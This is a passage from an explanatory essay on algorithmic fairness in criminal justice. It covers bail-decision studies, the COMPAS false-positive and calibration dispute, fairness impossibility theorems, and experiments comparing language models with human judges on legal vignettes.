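Using this test, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes in predicting failure to appear between 2008 and 2013. The other judges may have made such mistakes too, because the test only identifies judges whose decisions can't be explained any other way. The mistakes came from treating predictably safe and predictably risky defendants too much alike, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges released people at 75% risk almost as readily as people at 48%.

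The estimate depends on which facts may affect a judge's aims. In his main example, Rambachan allows judges to care about a defendant's race for its own sake, but assumes that they use other facts, such as missed court dates, only to predict risk. Suppose a judge knowingly accepts more risk with teenagers because she thinks jail harms them more. If we assume that age affects only her predictions, the test may count her leniency as a prediction mistake. Rambachan got his result under a range of such assumptions, which is reassuring. But he also proves that if every fact could affect a judge's aims, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, no pattern of decisions would reveal a mistake, so the 20% estimate would fall to zero.

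Rambachan can run his test among defendants of the same race, so a judge who fails it is bad at predicting but isn't necessarily prejudiced. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* nevertheless presents Rambachan's study as part of the debate over removing "bias-prone factors like age, race and gender".

His results support a more limited use of algorithms than the headline gains from the earlier study might suggest. He measures the success of a bail system by a weighted average of the failure rate among released defendants and the share of defendants jailed, assuming the worst about the missing outcomes. In the 2022 draft, replacing mistaken judges with an algorithm only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk never did worse than the judges and improved results by up to 20%. Replacing these judges completely had mixed effects, and could make the worst case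 up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight jailing gets relative to missed court dates. A plausible reason is that judges know something useful about defendants in the middle of the risk range, whose records don't clearly show whether to release them.

### Comparing defendants who are equally risky

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use random assignment to measure racial discrimination. In their New York data, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of this gap could reflect differences in risk, so they compare white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, either those who would fail to appear or be rearrested if released, or those who would do neither.

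This standard is based on effects, not intentions. Arnold and colleagues take it from the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court established in a 1971 case about a power company. The company required a high school diploma for promotion. This requirement excluded many Black employees and had little or nothing to do with how well they worked. The Court found it illegal regardless of the company's motive.

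Nobody can observe what each jailed defendant would have done, but the method only needs the average risk of each group. If a judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to that average. No New York judge is that lenient, so Arnold and colleagues extend the trend among judges with high release rates to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. If misconduct among released defendants is 32% for judges who release 70%, 35% for those who release 80%, and 38% for those who release 90%, extending the straight line to 100% gives an estimated average risk of 41% for the whole group.

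Each group's average risk then lets us compare release rates among equally risky defendants. Suppose a judge sees 100 Black defendants and releases 70, of whom 20 commit misconduct. If the group's average risk is 40%, she released 20 of the 40 who would commit misconduct (50%) and 50 of the 60 who would not (83%). She also sees 100 white defendants and releases 77, of whom 19 commit misconduct. If their average risk is 35%, she released 54% of those who would commit misconduct and 89% of those who would not. She released white defendants at a higher rate in both categories. Averaged over all 200 defendants, the gap between equally risky people is about 5.3 percentage points, compared with a gap of 7 points in the raw release rates.

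An error in the trend could change this result a lot. If the Black defendants' true average risk was 45%, perhaps because the people whom every judge jails are especially risky, the gap between equally risky people falls to about 2.9 points. If their true average risk was below 40%, the gap is larger than 5.3 points. The conclusion therefore depends on a part of the trend for which no judge provides data.

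In the real data, the most conservative estimate is that 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap, or 62%, remain when comparing equally risky defendants. The main finding held when the team changed how they extended the trend or defined misconduct. They estimate that at least 87% of the judges released white defendants and equally risky Black defendants at different rates. The gap was larger among stricter judges and smaller among new appointees. Comparing only defendants with similar charges and criminal histories would have missed some of this disparity, because those factors can themselves be why equally risky people are treated differently.

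Label bias probably makes the 4.2-point estimate too low. If police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, released Black defendants will be rearrested more often for the same behavior. They will then seem riskier than they are, and the method will attribute too much of the release gap to risk. Arnold and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to isolate what bail judges add to any earlier discrimination.

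Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) had earlier applied the same approach to a machine-learned predictor in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They gave it details of the current offense and the criminal record but not the defendant's race, and set its cutoff so that it would release 73% of defendants, as the judges did. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for equally risky Black defendants. A simpler formula modeled on a common risk tool had a gap of 6.7 points. An algorithm can produce a racial gap without using race as an input because its inputs are related to race.

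On these figures, the algorithm had a larger gap than the judges' 4.2 points, in the same city and at the same release rate. The comparison is rough, since 4.2 is the most conservative estimate for the judges, but it doesn't support the idea that removing race from the data makes an algorithm less discriminatory than a person. Kleinberg and colleagues did find that an algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities together. The two findings are compatible, because a release rule designed to reduce disparities can do so even when a rule that simply releases the lowest-risk people doesn't. Quotas for judges also reduced disparities in simulations by Arnold and colleagues. Setting release quotas by race for the most discriminatory judges cut the average gap between equally risky defendants by 36%, and setting them for every judge almost eliminated it.

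If Arnold and colleagues had used only released defendants, they would have underestimated the algorithm's gap by 1.2 points. They call the scope for bias from missing outcomes small, though it would probably be larger in a city that jailed most defendants. Their correction also depends on the same kind of trend as the rest of the method.

In their estimates, the algorithm's racial gap comes mainly from defendants who would commit misconduct. It recommended release for about 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. A test limited to that group could therefore have missed the discrimination.

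## Choosing a measure of fairness between groups

Whether an audit finds a racial gap can depend on which defendants the auditor compares, as the New York bail data showed. Someone therefore has to choose which comparison to use as the test of bias. The best-known dispute over that choice concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

### The COMPAS dispute

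In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as high risk. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with some percentages calculated from its counts.

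| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high risk, while white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have been rated low risk.

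Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a flag meant about the same for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were rearrested. Other researchers checked the individual scores and found them roughly calibrated for both races. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing the view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the view was very different for a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged person is to reoffend, while someone who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be flagged.

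Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as high risk inflated the false positive rates. It did, but the racial gap remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

In ProPublica's own table, 63% of Black defendants with a higher score reoffended, against 59% of white defendants with one. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly claims that the white defendants were more likely to reoffend, because a higher score multiplied a white defendant's odds of rearrest by 2.23 and a Black defendant's by only 1.61. White defendants' odds rose by a larger factor, but from a lower starting point.

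### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the two sides' figures. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate, then:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting the flags in a group of *N* people. Of these people, *pN* will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. (With a PPV of 60%, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones.) Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who won't reoffend gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

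If a tool has the same PPV and FNR in two groups, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In Broward County, p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, its false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.91, so different base rates explain most, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica found.

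The formula also shows how a data error affects the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the data set inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. If we hold those two rates fixed and use the corrected rearrest rate, the overall PPV falls from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore barely changes ProPublica's evidence, but it means that almost half of the flags Northpointe defended were wrong.

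A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS kept the positive predictive values (PPVs) equal and lowered the Black false positive rate to match the white one, it would rate around 70% of Black defendants who reoffend as low risk, compared with 28% now. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

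The effect of unequal false positive rates depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose each flag adds a year to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, flags would add about two and a half months more to Black defendants' sentences than to white defendants', on average (12 months times the gap of 21 percentage points). If a flag instead led to a place in a job program, the same gap would favor Black defendants. Chouldechova found that among people who weren't rearrested, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

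### Two judges who are each biased by one measure

The same arithmetic applies when we compare a machine with a person. Suppose each judges two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group 500 will reoffend, and in the second 200 will. Both judges miss 40% of the people who will reoffend, and they differ only in whom they wrongly flag.

| | Machine, first group | Machine, second group | Human, first group | Human, second group |
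|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 | 125 | 200 |
| Wrongly passed | 200 | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| Correctly passed | 300 | 720 | 375 | 600 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 71% | 37.5% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

By Northpointe's measure, the machine is unbiased and the human is biased against the second group, where most of the human's flags are wrong. By ProPublica's measure, the human is unbiased and the machine is biased against the first group, because it is four times as likely to flag harmless members of that group as harmless members of the second.

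The machine makes 560 mistakes and the human makes 605, but these totals don't show which judge is fairer, because only the second group benefits from the difference. In that group, the machine wrongly flags 80 people and the human wrongly flags 200. In the first group, the machine wrongly flags 200 people and the human wrongly flags 125, so a harmless defendant from that group would be right to prefer the human.

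Equal PPVs don't guarantee that a low-risk label means the same thing for both groups. Among the people the machine labels low risk, 40% of those in the first group reoffend, compared with 10% in the second. COMPAS had a milder version of this problem. Among the defendants it rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants were rearrested, compared with 29% of white defendants.

### The theorem for probabilities

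*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities. The paper considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who will reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who won't. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

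To sketch the proof, let *y* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *x* the average score of people who won't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)](1 − *y*). This gives *x* = 1 − *y* for a group with a base rate of 50% and *x* = (1 − *y*)/4 for a group with a base rate of 20%. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and there is no conflict.

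*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration can be compatible with equal error rates, so the theorem is slightly misstated when people summarize it, as they often do, as ruling this out. Suppose the human judge in the example gives the people she flags a score of 71% in the first group and 37.5% in the second, and the people she passes 35% and 12%. Those are the true reoffending rates, so her scores are calibrated. Flagging everyone above 36% reproduces the flags in the table exactly, which gives equal error rates in both groups. But she can't equalize the average scores. People who will reoffend average 56% in the first group and 27% in the second.

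Both proofs apply to human judges as well as AI ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan say explicitly that their result covers human decision-makers, and Chouldechova's formula requires only that someone sort people into two categories. So an auditor who finds that an AI judge has unequal false positive rates hasn't yet shown that it is more biased than the human judge it would replace. If the groups' base rates differ, an imperfect human judge must also fail one of these measures, and the auditor has to find out which one and by how much.

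The theorem is also a poor excuse for bad results, because it only rules out having equal false positive rates and equal PPVs at the same time. A third judge might match the machine in the first group but wrongly flag 160 people in the second. That judge's false positive rates would be 40% and 20%, and the PPVs would be 60% and 43%. Both measures would then differ between the groups, although the theorem requires only one of them to differ.

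### When error rates mislead

One response to the conflict is to argue that some of the measures were never good tests of bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue this about error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They think a fair court estimates each person's risk as accurately as it can and then applies one cutoff to everybody. The right cutoff depends on how the good of preventing a crime compares with the harm of jailing someone. If the good is twice as large as the harm, the court should jail people whose risk is above 50%.

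A court that treats people with the same risk in the same way will still usually have unequal error rates between groups. Suppose we know every defendant's true risk, which is either 60% or 20%, and the court jails everyone above 50%. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 have the higher risk, and in another group of 1,000, 100 do. The court wrongly jails 200 of the 600 harmless people in the first group (33%) and 40 of the 760 harmless people in the second (5%).

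Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination shows up in how a court treats people at the margin, close to the cutoff, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. PPV has the same defect. In the two-judge example, the human could be applying a 36% cutoff to everybody and the machine a 50% cutoff, and then neither would be discriminating at the margin.

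Corbett-Davies and Goel also estimate the effects of equalizing false positive rates in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offenses. They assume society would jail four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes the right cutoff a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalize the false positive rates would then be to jail white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The 2018 draft swaps these two numbers, but only this order fits its explanation that white defendants would face too strict a standard.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would be jailed, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. Since most victims of violence know their attacker, Black neighborhoods would suffer much of the harm from the lenient cutoff.

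False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose a court wrongly jails 200 of a group's 500 harmless defendants, a rate of 40%. Prosecutors then start charging 300 more harmless members of the group with minor drug offenses, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 200 in 800, or 25%, although the group is worse off. Making predictions less accurate can also equalize the rates between groups. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants in the Broward data less accurate, the false positive rates became equal once the scores ranked only 57% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing.

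This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of bias. But it works only if the risk estimates are accurate for both groups, and they may not be if the arrest records are biased.

### Whether calibration is enough

Calibration is an easier test to pass than it sounds. Suppose half the loan applicants in a neighborhood have a 5% chance of defaulting and the other half have a 35% chance. A bank that looks only at addresses will give them all a score of 20%, which is calibrated. If it rejects anyone who scores above 15%, it will reject them all. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood. A bank that wanted to avoid minority customers could do so by ignoring applicants' incomes, and its scores would still be perfectly calibrated.

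Developers also tend to get calibration without trying. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that ordinary machine learning, with no fairness requirement, tends to produce scores that are calibrated within groups. It also shows that these scores violate other fairness criteria more as they get closer to the best possible predictions. A vendor's report that a tool is calibrated by race may therefore show only that the tool was trained competently.

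A score can be calibrated for one pair of groups and not for another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County but not by sex. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county didn't use. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court has approved this because it makes the scores more accurate.

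A test may still be necessary for fairness even if it isn't sufficient. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the only one of eleven proposed statistical criteria that might be necessary for fairness. He imagines giving each person a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then assigning people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads if the label is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. This is clearly fair to the people in both rooms.

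Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and eight with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labeled 0.6 and ten with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels say, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the PPVs are 75% and 60%. Of the eleven criteria, the algorithm satisfies only calibration. Hedden concludes that the other ten can't be requirements of fairness, though he accepts that violating them may be evidence that something else is wrong.

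His critics reply that the coin example doesn't carry over to people. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that his argument doesn't apply to most machine learning systems in use. Hedden partly anticipated this. He points out that we could get the same result by sending real defendants into two rooms at random and scoring them with any calibrated algorithm. But race, unlike a randomly assigned room, affects where people live, how police treat them and which facts end up in their files, as Hedden acknowledges. A coin's label also tells us everything there is to know about the coin, whereas a risk score depends on what data the developers chose to collect. If that data separates safe from risky people well for one race and badly for the other, the scores can be calibrated for both and still treat the second group as the bank treated the neighborhood. The coin example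 shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, which is all Hedden needs, but it doesn't show how often they are a sign of unfairness in court.

Other critics doubt that even calibration is necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't demand it in other settings, such as hiring. If 80% of the men a manager rates as promising do well and 70% of the women do, few people would say that this alone makes the manager unfair, and it's hard to see why we should judge an algorithm differently. Hedden would answer that the manager's rating means something different for men and women, so anyone who relies on it treats them differently.

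A more practical problem with using calibration to compare an AI judge with a human one is that human judges rarely state probabilities. A judge who denies bail doesn't write down that she puts the risk at 40%, so an auditor usually has to use measures that need only her decisions.

### Hellman's defense of error rates

The law professor Deborah Hellman thinks the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020), she argues that equal predictive value is about what a judge should believe, while fairness is usually about what a judge should do.

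Her examples show that the right action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, not only on what is probably true. A pediatrician recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, although the baby almost certainly hasn't been bitten, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit.

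Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS it was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. The tool was thus more likely to rate a Black defendant who didn't reoffend as high risk than to rate one who did as low risk, and the reverse was true for white defendants. In the two-judge example, the human's ratio is the same in both groups, while the machine's is 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Hellman regards a difference in the ratio between groups as a reason to suspect that the data is biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself.

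Her examples seem to support Corbett-Davies and Goel at least as well. The juror needs to know how likely it is that John threw the punch and which standard of proof applies, not how often juries wrongly convict people of John's race. The court that jailed everyone with a 60% risk had ratios of 1.33 and 0.07, although it weighed the two kinds of mistake identically for everybody. An unequal ratio may still be a useful warning sign, but many courts that apply a single standard will have unequal ratios too.

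The two sides agree more about remedies. Hellman thinks the best way to reduce unfairness is to make the tool more accurate, if necessary by letting it use race to determine which other facts matter. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones, and a tool that doesn't use race has to give it the same weight for both. Hellman argues that American law, which many developers assume forbids this, is less of an obstacle than they think. Corbett-Davies and Goel also defend using protected traits when doing so improves the estimates.

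Better information is a more attractive remedy than deliberately making predictions worse. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that a developer who insists on calibration can equalize only one kind of error between groups, such as the false negative rate, and that the result will be no better than randomizing some of an existing tool's predictions. Defendants would probably object if they learned that a court had randomized predictions about them in the name of fairness.

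### Settling for nearly equal

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which courts may not need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if a small margin of error is allowed, many possible models have roughly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this.

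Chouldechova's formula shows how a tool can have similar PPVs, FNRs and false positive rates for two groups whose base rates differ. In Broward County, the base rates were 51% and 39%. If a tool had a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 40% in the first group, and a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% in the second, its false positive rates would be about 27% and 22%. None of the three measures would differ by more than five percentage points between the groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same PPVs and FNRs would give false positive rates of about 26% and 9%, a gap of about 17 points.

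The formula shows only that such a tool is arithmetically possible. Somebody would still have to build one that is more accurate than COMPAS, which missed 48% of white reoffenders at a false positive rate of 23%, while the tool in the example misses only 35% at about the same rate. A tolerance in percentage points also allows large relative differences when the rates are low. Bell and colleagues found that the measures are easier to reconcile when only a few people can be selected, for instance when a program has few places. But if a court flags very few people, false positive rates of 1% and 5% fall within a five-point tolerance, even though a harmless member of one group is five times as likely to be flagged.

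Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that their own three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or the predictions are approximately perfect. The two results are compatible, because a tolerance of a few points can cover a noticeable difference in base rates. An auditor therefore learns more from the size of a gap than from its existence. An AI judge and a human judge will both fail exact equality, but one may miss it by three points and the other by twenty.

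### Adding more measures

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of fairness measures, however long, can certify that an algorithm is fair. The name comes from the slogan of the Pokémon games, in which players try to catch every creature.

Most fairness criteria compare an average between two groups, such as the share of people flagged. Groups can match on a limited number of averages and still differ. Suppose half the defendants in each of two groups are young and half have a prior conviction. In one group everyone with a conviction is young, and in the other everyone with a conviction is old. Separate checks on age and convictions will show no difference, but a rule that flags young people with convictions will flag half of the first group and nobody in the second. We could add a check for that combination, but by the theorem the groups could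 then differ in some other way. Unlike the older results, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

The proof treats any difference between the groups' data as a violation of some criterion, whether or not anyone would care about it. Hedden's two rooms differ in this sense, yet the algorithm that reads the coins is perfectly fair. So the theorem doesn't show that every algorithm is unfair, but it does show that a vendor can't claim to have ruled out unfairness by passing a list of tests. A further result is that well-chosen checks shrink the largest difference that could remain, although under the paper's assumptions it never reaches zero.

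Matsui Smola and Smola also consider three familiar measures of fairness: whether scores are distributed alike in both groups, whether they are distributed alike in both groups among people with the same outcome, and whether the same score means the same risk in both groups. They show that when base rates differ, no imperfect score can meet two of these requirements and still be useful.

The paper proves that removing everything in the data that reveals a person's group fails too. If base rates differ, data that contains no information about the group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also contains no information about who will reoffend. A developer can instead remove some of the group information, but the further apart the base rates are, the less fair the tool will be at the same predictive power. For example, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American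 data tend to be younger than white ones, so a tool that uses age is partly using race. But age is one of the best predictors available, and without it the two-fact bail checklist would include only missed court dates.

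## Testing language models against judges on the same legal cases

A decision on a question of law can't be checked against a later outcome, so researchers compare language models with judges in vignette experiments that give both the same case file. They vary details that should affect the decision, such as a precedent, and details that shouldn't.

### A general's appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges just under an hour to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a general who had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers' pay while knowing that it was killing civilians. A trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting the group's crimes. Both sides agreed on the facts,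 including that he hadn't aimed his help at the crimes. The only question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime, in which case he would go free.

Each judge got one of two precedents. In one, the tribunal had recently held that aiding and abetting doesn't require specific direction, and in the other, it had described aiding and abetting as specifically directed. Neither precedent settled the matter. In the briefs, which are in the study's online appendix, the defense answered the first precedent by arguing that the statement made no difference to the outcome of the earlier case, and the prosecution answered the second by arguing that the statement was quoted out of context.

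Each judge's case also involved one of two generals, who differed in ways that don't affect the legal meaning of aiding and abetting. Ante Horvat, a Croat, had met with NATO to help enforce a no-fly zone, expressed deep regret in his brief, and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, expressed no regret and later chaired the United Serbia Party.

The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two generals' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the generals' characteristics.

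The size of the effect is very uncertain. With about 16 judges per general, the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. The experiment was also probably too small to detect a precedent effect of 30 points, so it doesn't show that federal judges ignore precedent. According to a summary that Bownds (2017) reprinted in *Decision-making*, Spamann and Klöhn hesitated to draw strong policy conclusions and called for replication.

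The two generals also differ in several ways, so a judge moved by Horvat's regret would look the same in the data as one who dislikes Serbs, although most people would think the second much worse.

### The same appeal before GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. The precedent strongly affected its decisions but the defendant's character didn't, which was the opposite of how the judges had decided. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

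Posner and Saran tried to make the model act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The language model Claude wrote, and Posner and Saran lightly edited, a summary of the paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The summary suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but an experiment on one model can't show that, and the model's training seems a more likely cause.

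Posner gave an explanation of this kind in his 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind the decisions. His explanation fits the judges' silence about the two generals. Judges often cite precedents in their opinions but rarely admit to liking a defendant, so a model trained on those opinions may have learned to imitate how judges explain their decisions, which can differ from how they make them.

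Following the precedent more closely doesn't necessarily mean following the law more closely. One of the two precedents was a passing description in a case about something else, and a good lawyer might give it little weight. The experiment shows that GPT-4o responded to precedent, but not that it gave precedent the right weight.

### A car accident in two states

A second experiment with judges is easier to score, because the law seems to require a particular answer. In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident and had them decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The choice could determine whether the injured plaintiff received full compensation or a capped amount.

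Klerman and Spamann had half of the judges apply an old rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened, and the other half apply a modern standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The two can conflict. If two Nebraskans have an accident in Kansas, the rule selects Kansas law, while the standard may well favor Nebraska law because both live there. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

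They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported stronger evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published version they call this evidence weak too.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally required answer every time, while the judges chose it about half the time. Some other models made errors.

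Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges in the accident case, so describing this as a machine that ignores sympathy beating judges who can't would mix up the two experiments. The judges made many errors for other reasons, which we can't identify from a score of about one half.

The table shows why, using a simplified version of the experiment. The parties always live in one state and have their accident in the other, and only one of the states caps damages. The last two columns show how often two imaginary judges would be right.

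| Test the court must apply | Where the accident happened | Correct result | Judge who never applies the cap | Judge who always uses the law of the accident's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | State with a cap | Capped | Wrong | Right |
| Rule | State without a cap | Full | Right | Right |
| Standard | State with a cap | Full | Right | Wrong |
| Standard | State without a cap | Capped | Wrong | Wrong |

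Both judges are right half the time. The judge who never applies the cap is biased toward plaintiffs. The judge who always uses the law of the accident's location applies the wrong test in two cases, but one mistake hurts the plaintiff and the other hurts the defendant. That judge is more like the referee who misunderstands a rule and penalizes both teams equally. A judge who tosses a coin is also right half the time, but that judge's errors are random.

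The real judges showed signs of the first two patterns. In a summary for a blog on conflict of laws, Spamann and Klerman report some bias toward plaintiffs under both tests, and that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the old rule instead. Many judges also awarded full compensation when the law seemed to require a cap. So the experiment found a bias in human judges, but it favored the plaintiff whether or not she was the sympathetic party.

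GPT-5's perfect score comes from a handful of versions of one legal problem, and repeating the same question many times shows only that the model answers it consistently. Klerman and Spamann's paper had been online since 2021, so the newer models may have learned about the case in training. Posner and Saran count every departure from the expected answer as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. That discretion doesn't excuse departures in the half of the cases governed by the old rule.

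### Models asked to weigh law against justice

In both experiments, a judge who followed the law had no obvious reason to feel bad about it. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examines what happens when the law and justice conflict. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

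The people balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasoning. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Since an instruction can reverse the models' formalism, it seems unlikely to be built in, but they do seem to lack a middle position.

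The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir told them to consider sympathy for the litigants, or asked them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own. Posner and Saran had tried both approaches on GPT-4o without success, so the effect of a prompt may depend on the case. The two studies also differ on precedent, which strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal but made little difference in Katz and Zamir's experiments. This may be because precedent matters most when the rule is unclear, as it was in the appeal.

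Katz and Zamir also found much less noise among the models than among people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences again varied less, and they were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper presents this as evidence of greater accuracy, on the grounds that a model that passes this test must be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

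That doesn't follow, because being close to the judges' average is a good sign only if that average is about right. The judges in the earlier example give 38 months on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If their sentences follow a bell curve, a typical one is about 8 months from the average. A machine that always gives 45 months is only 7 months from it, so it passes the test. But if the correct sentence is 30 months, the machine's squared error is 15² = 225, while the judges' averages 8² + 10² = 164.

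Two consistent models can also disagree with each other. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, draws on a study of how different models treat breach of contract, and concludes that choosing a model is now an exercise of legal judgment. Such differences would be serious between AI judges. A party before human judges may draw a strict one or a lenient one, but if a whole court system adopts one model, its leaning affects everybody, so a difference that was noise between judges becomes a bias across the system.

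Published comparisons are well out of date, because by late 2026 the companies had replaced every model in these experiments. *Silicon Formalism* suggests that newer models follow rules more strictly, but the trend comes from a few models on one problem. One of the more recent tests concerns what a "reasonable person" would do, a standard that no formula can capture. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel found that chatbots performed well in some areas but showed worrisome trends. Such a test needs a human benchmark because the law defines the standard by reference to people.

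### Whether following the rule is less biased

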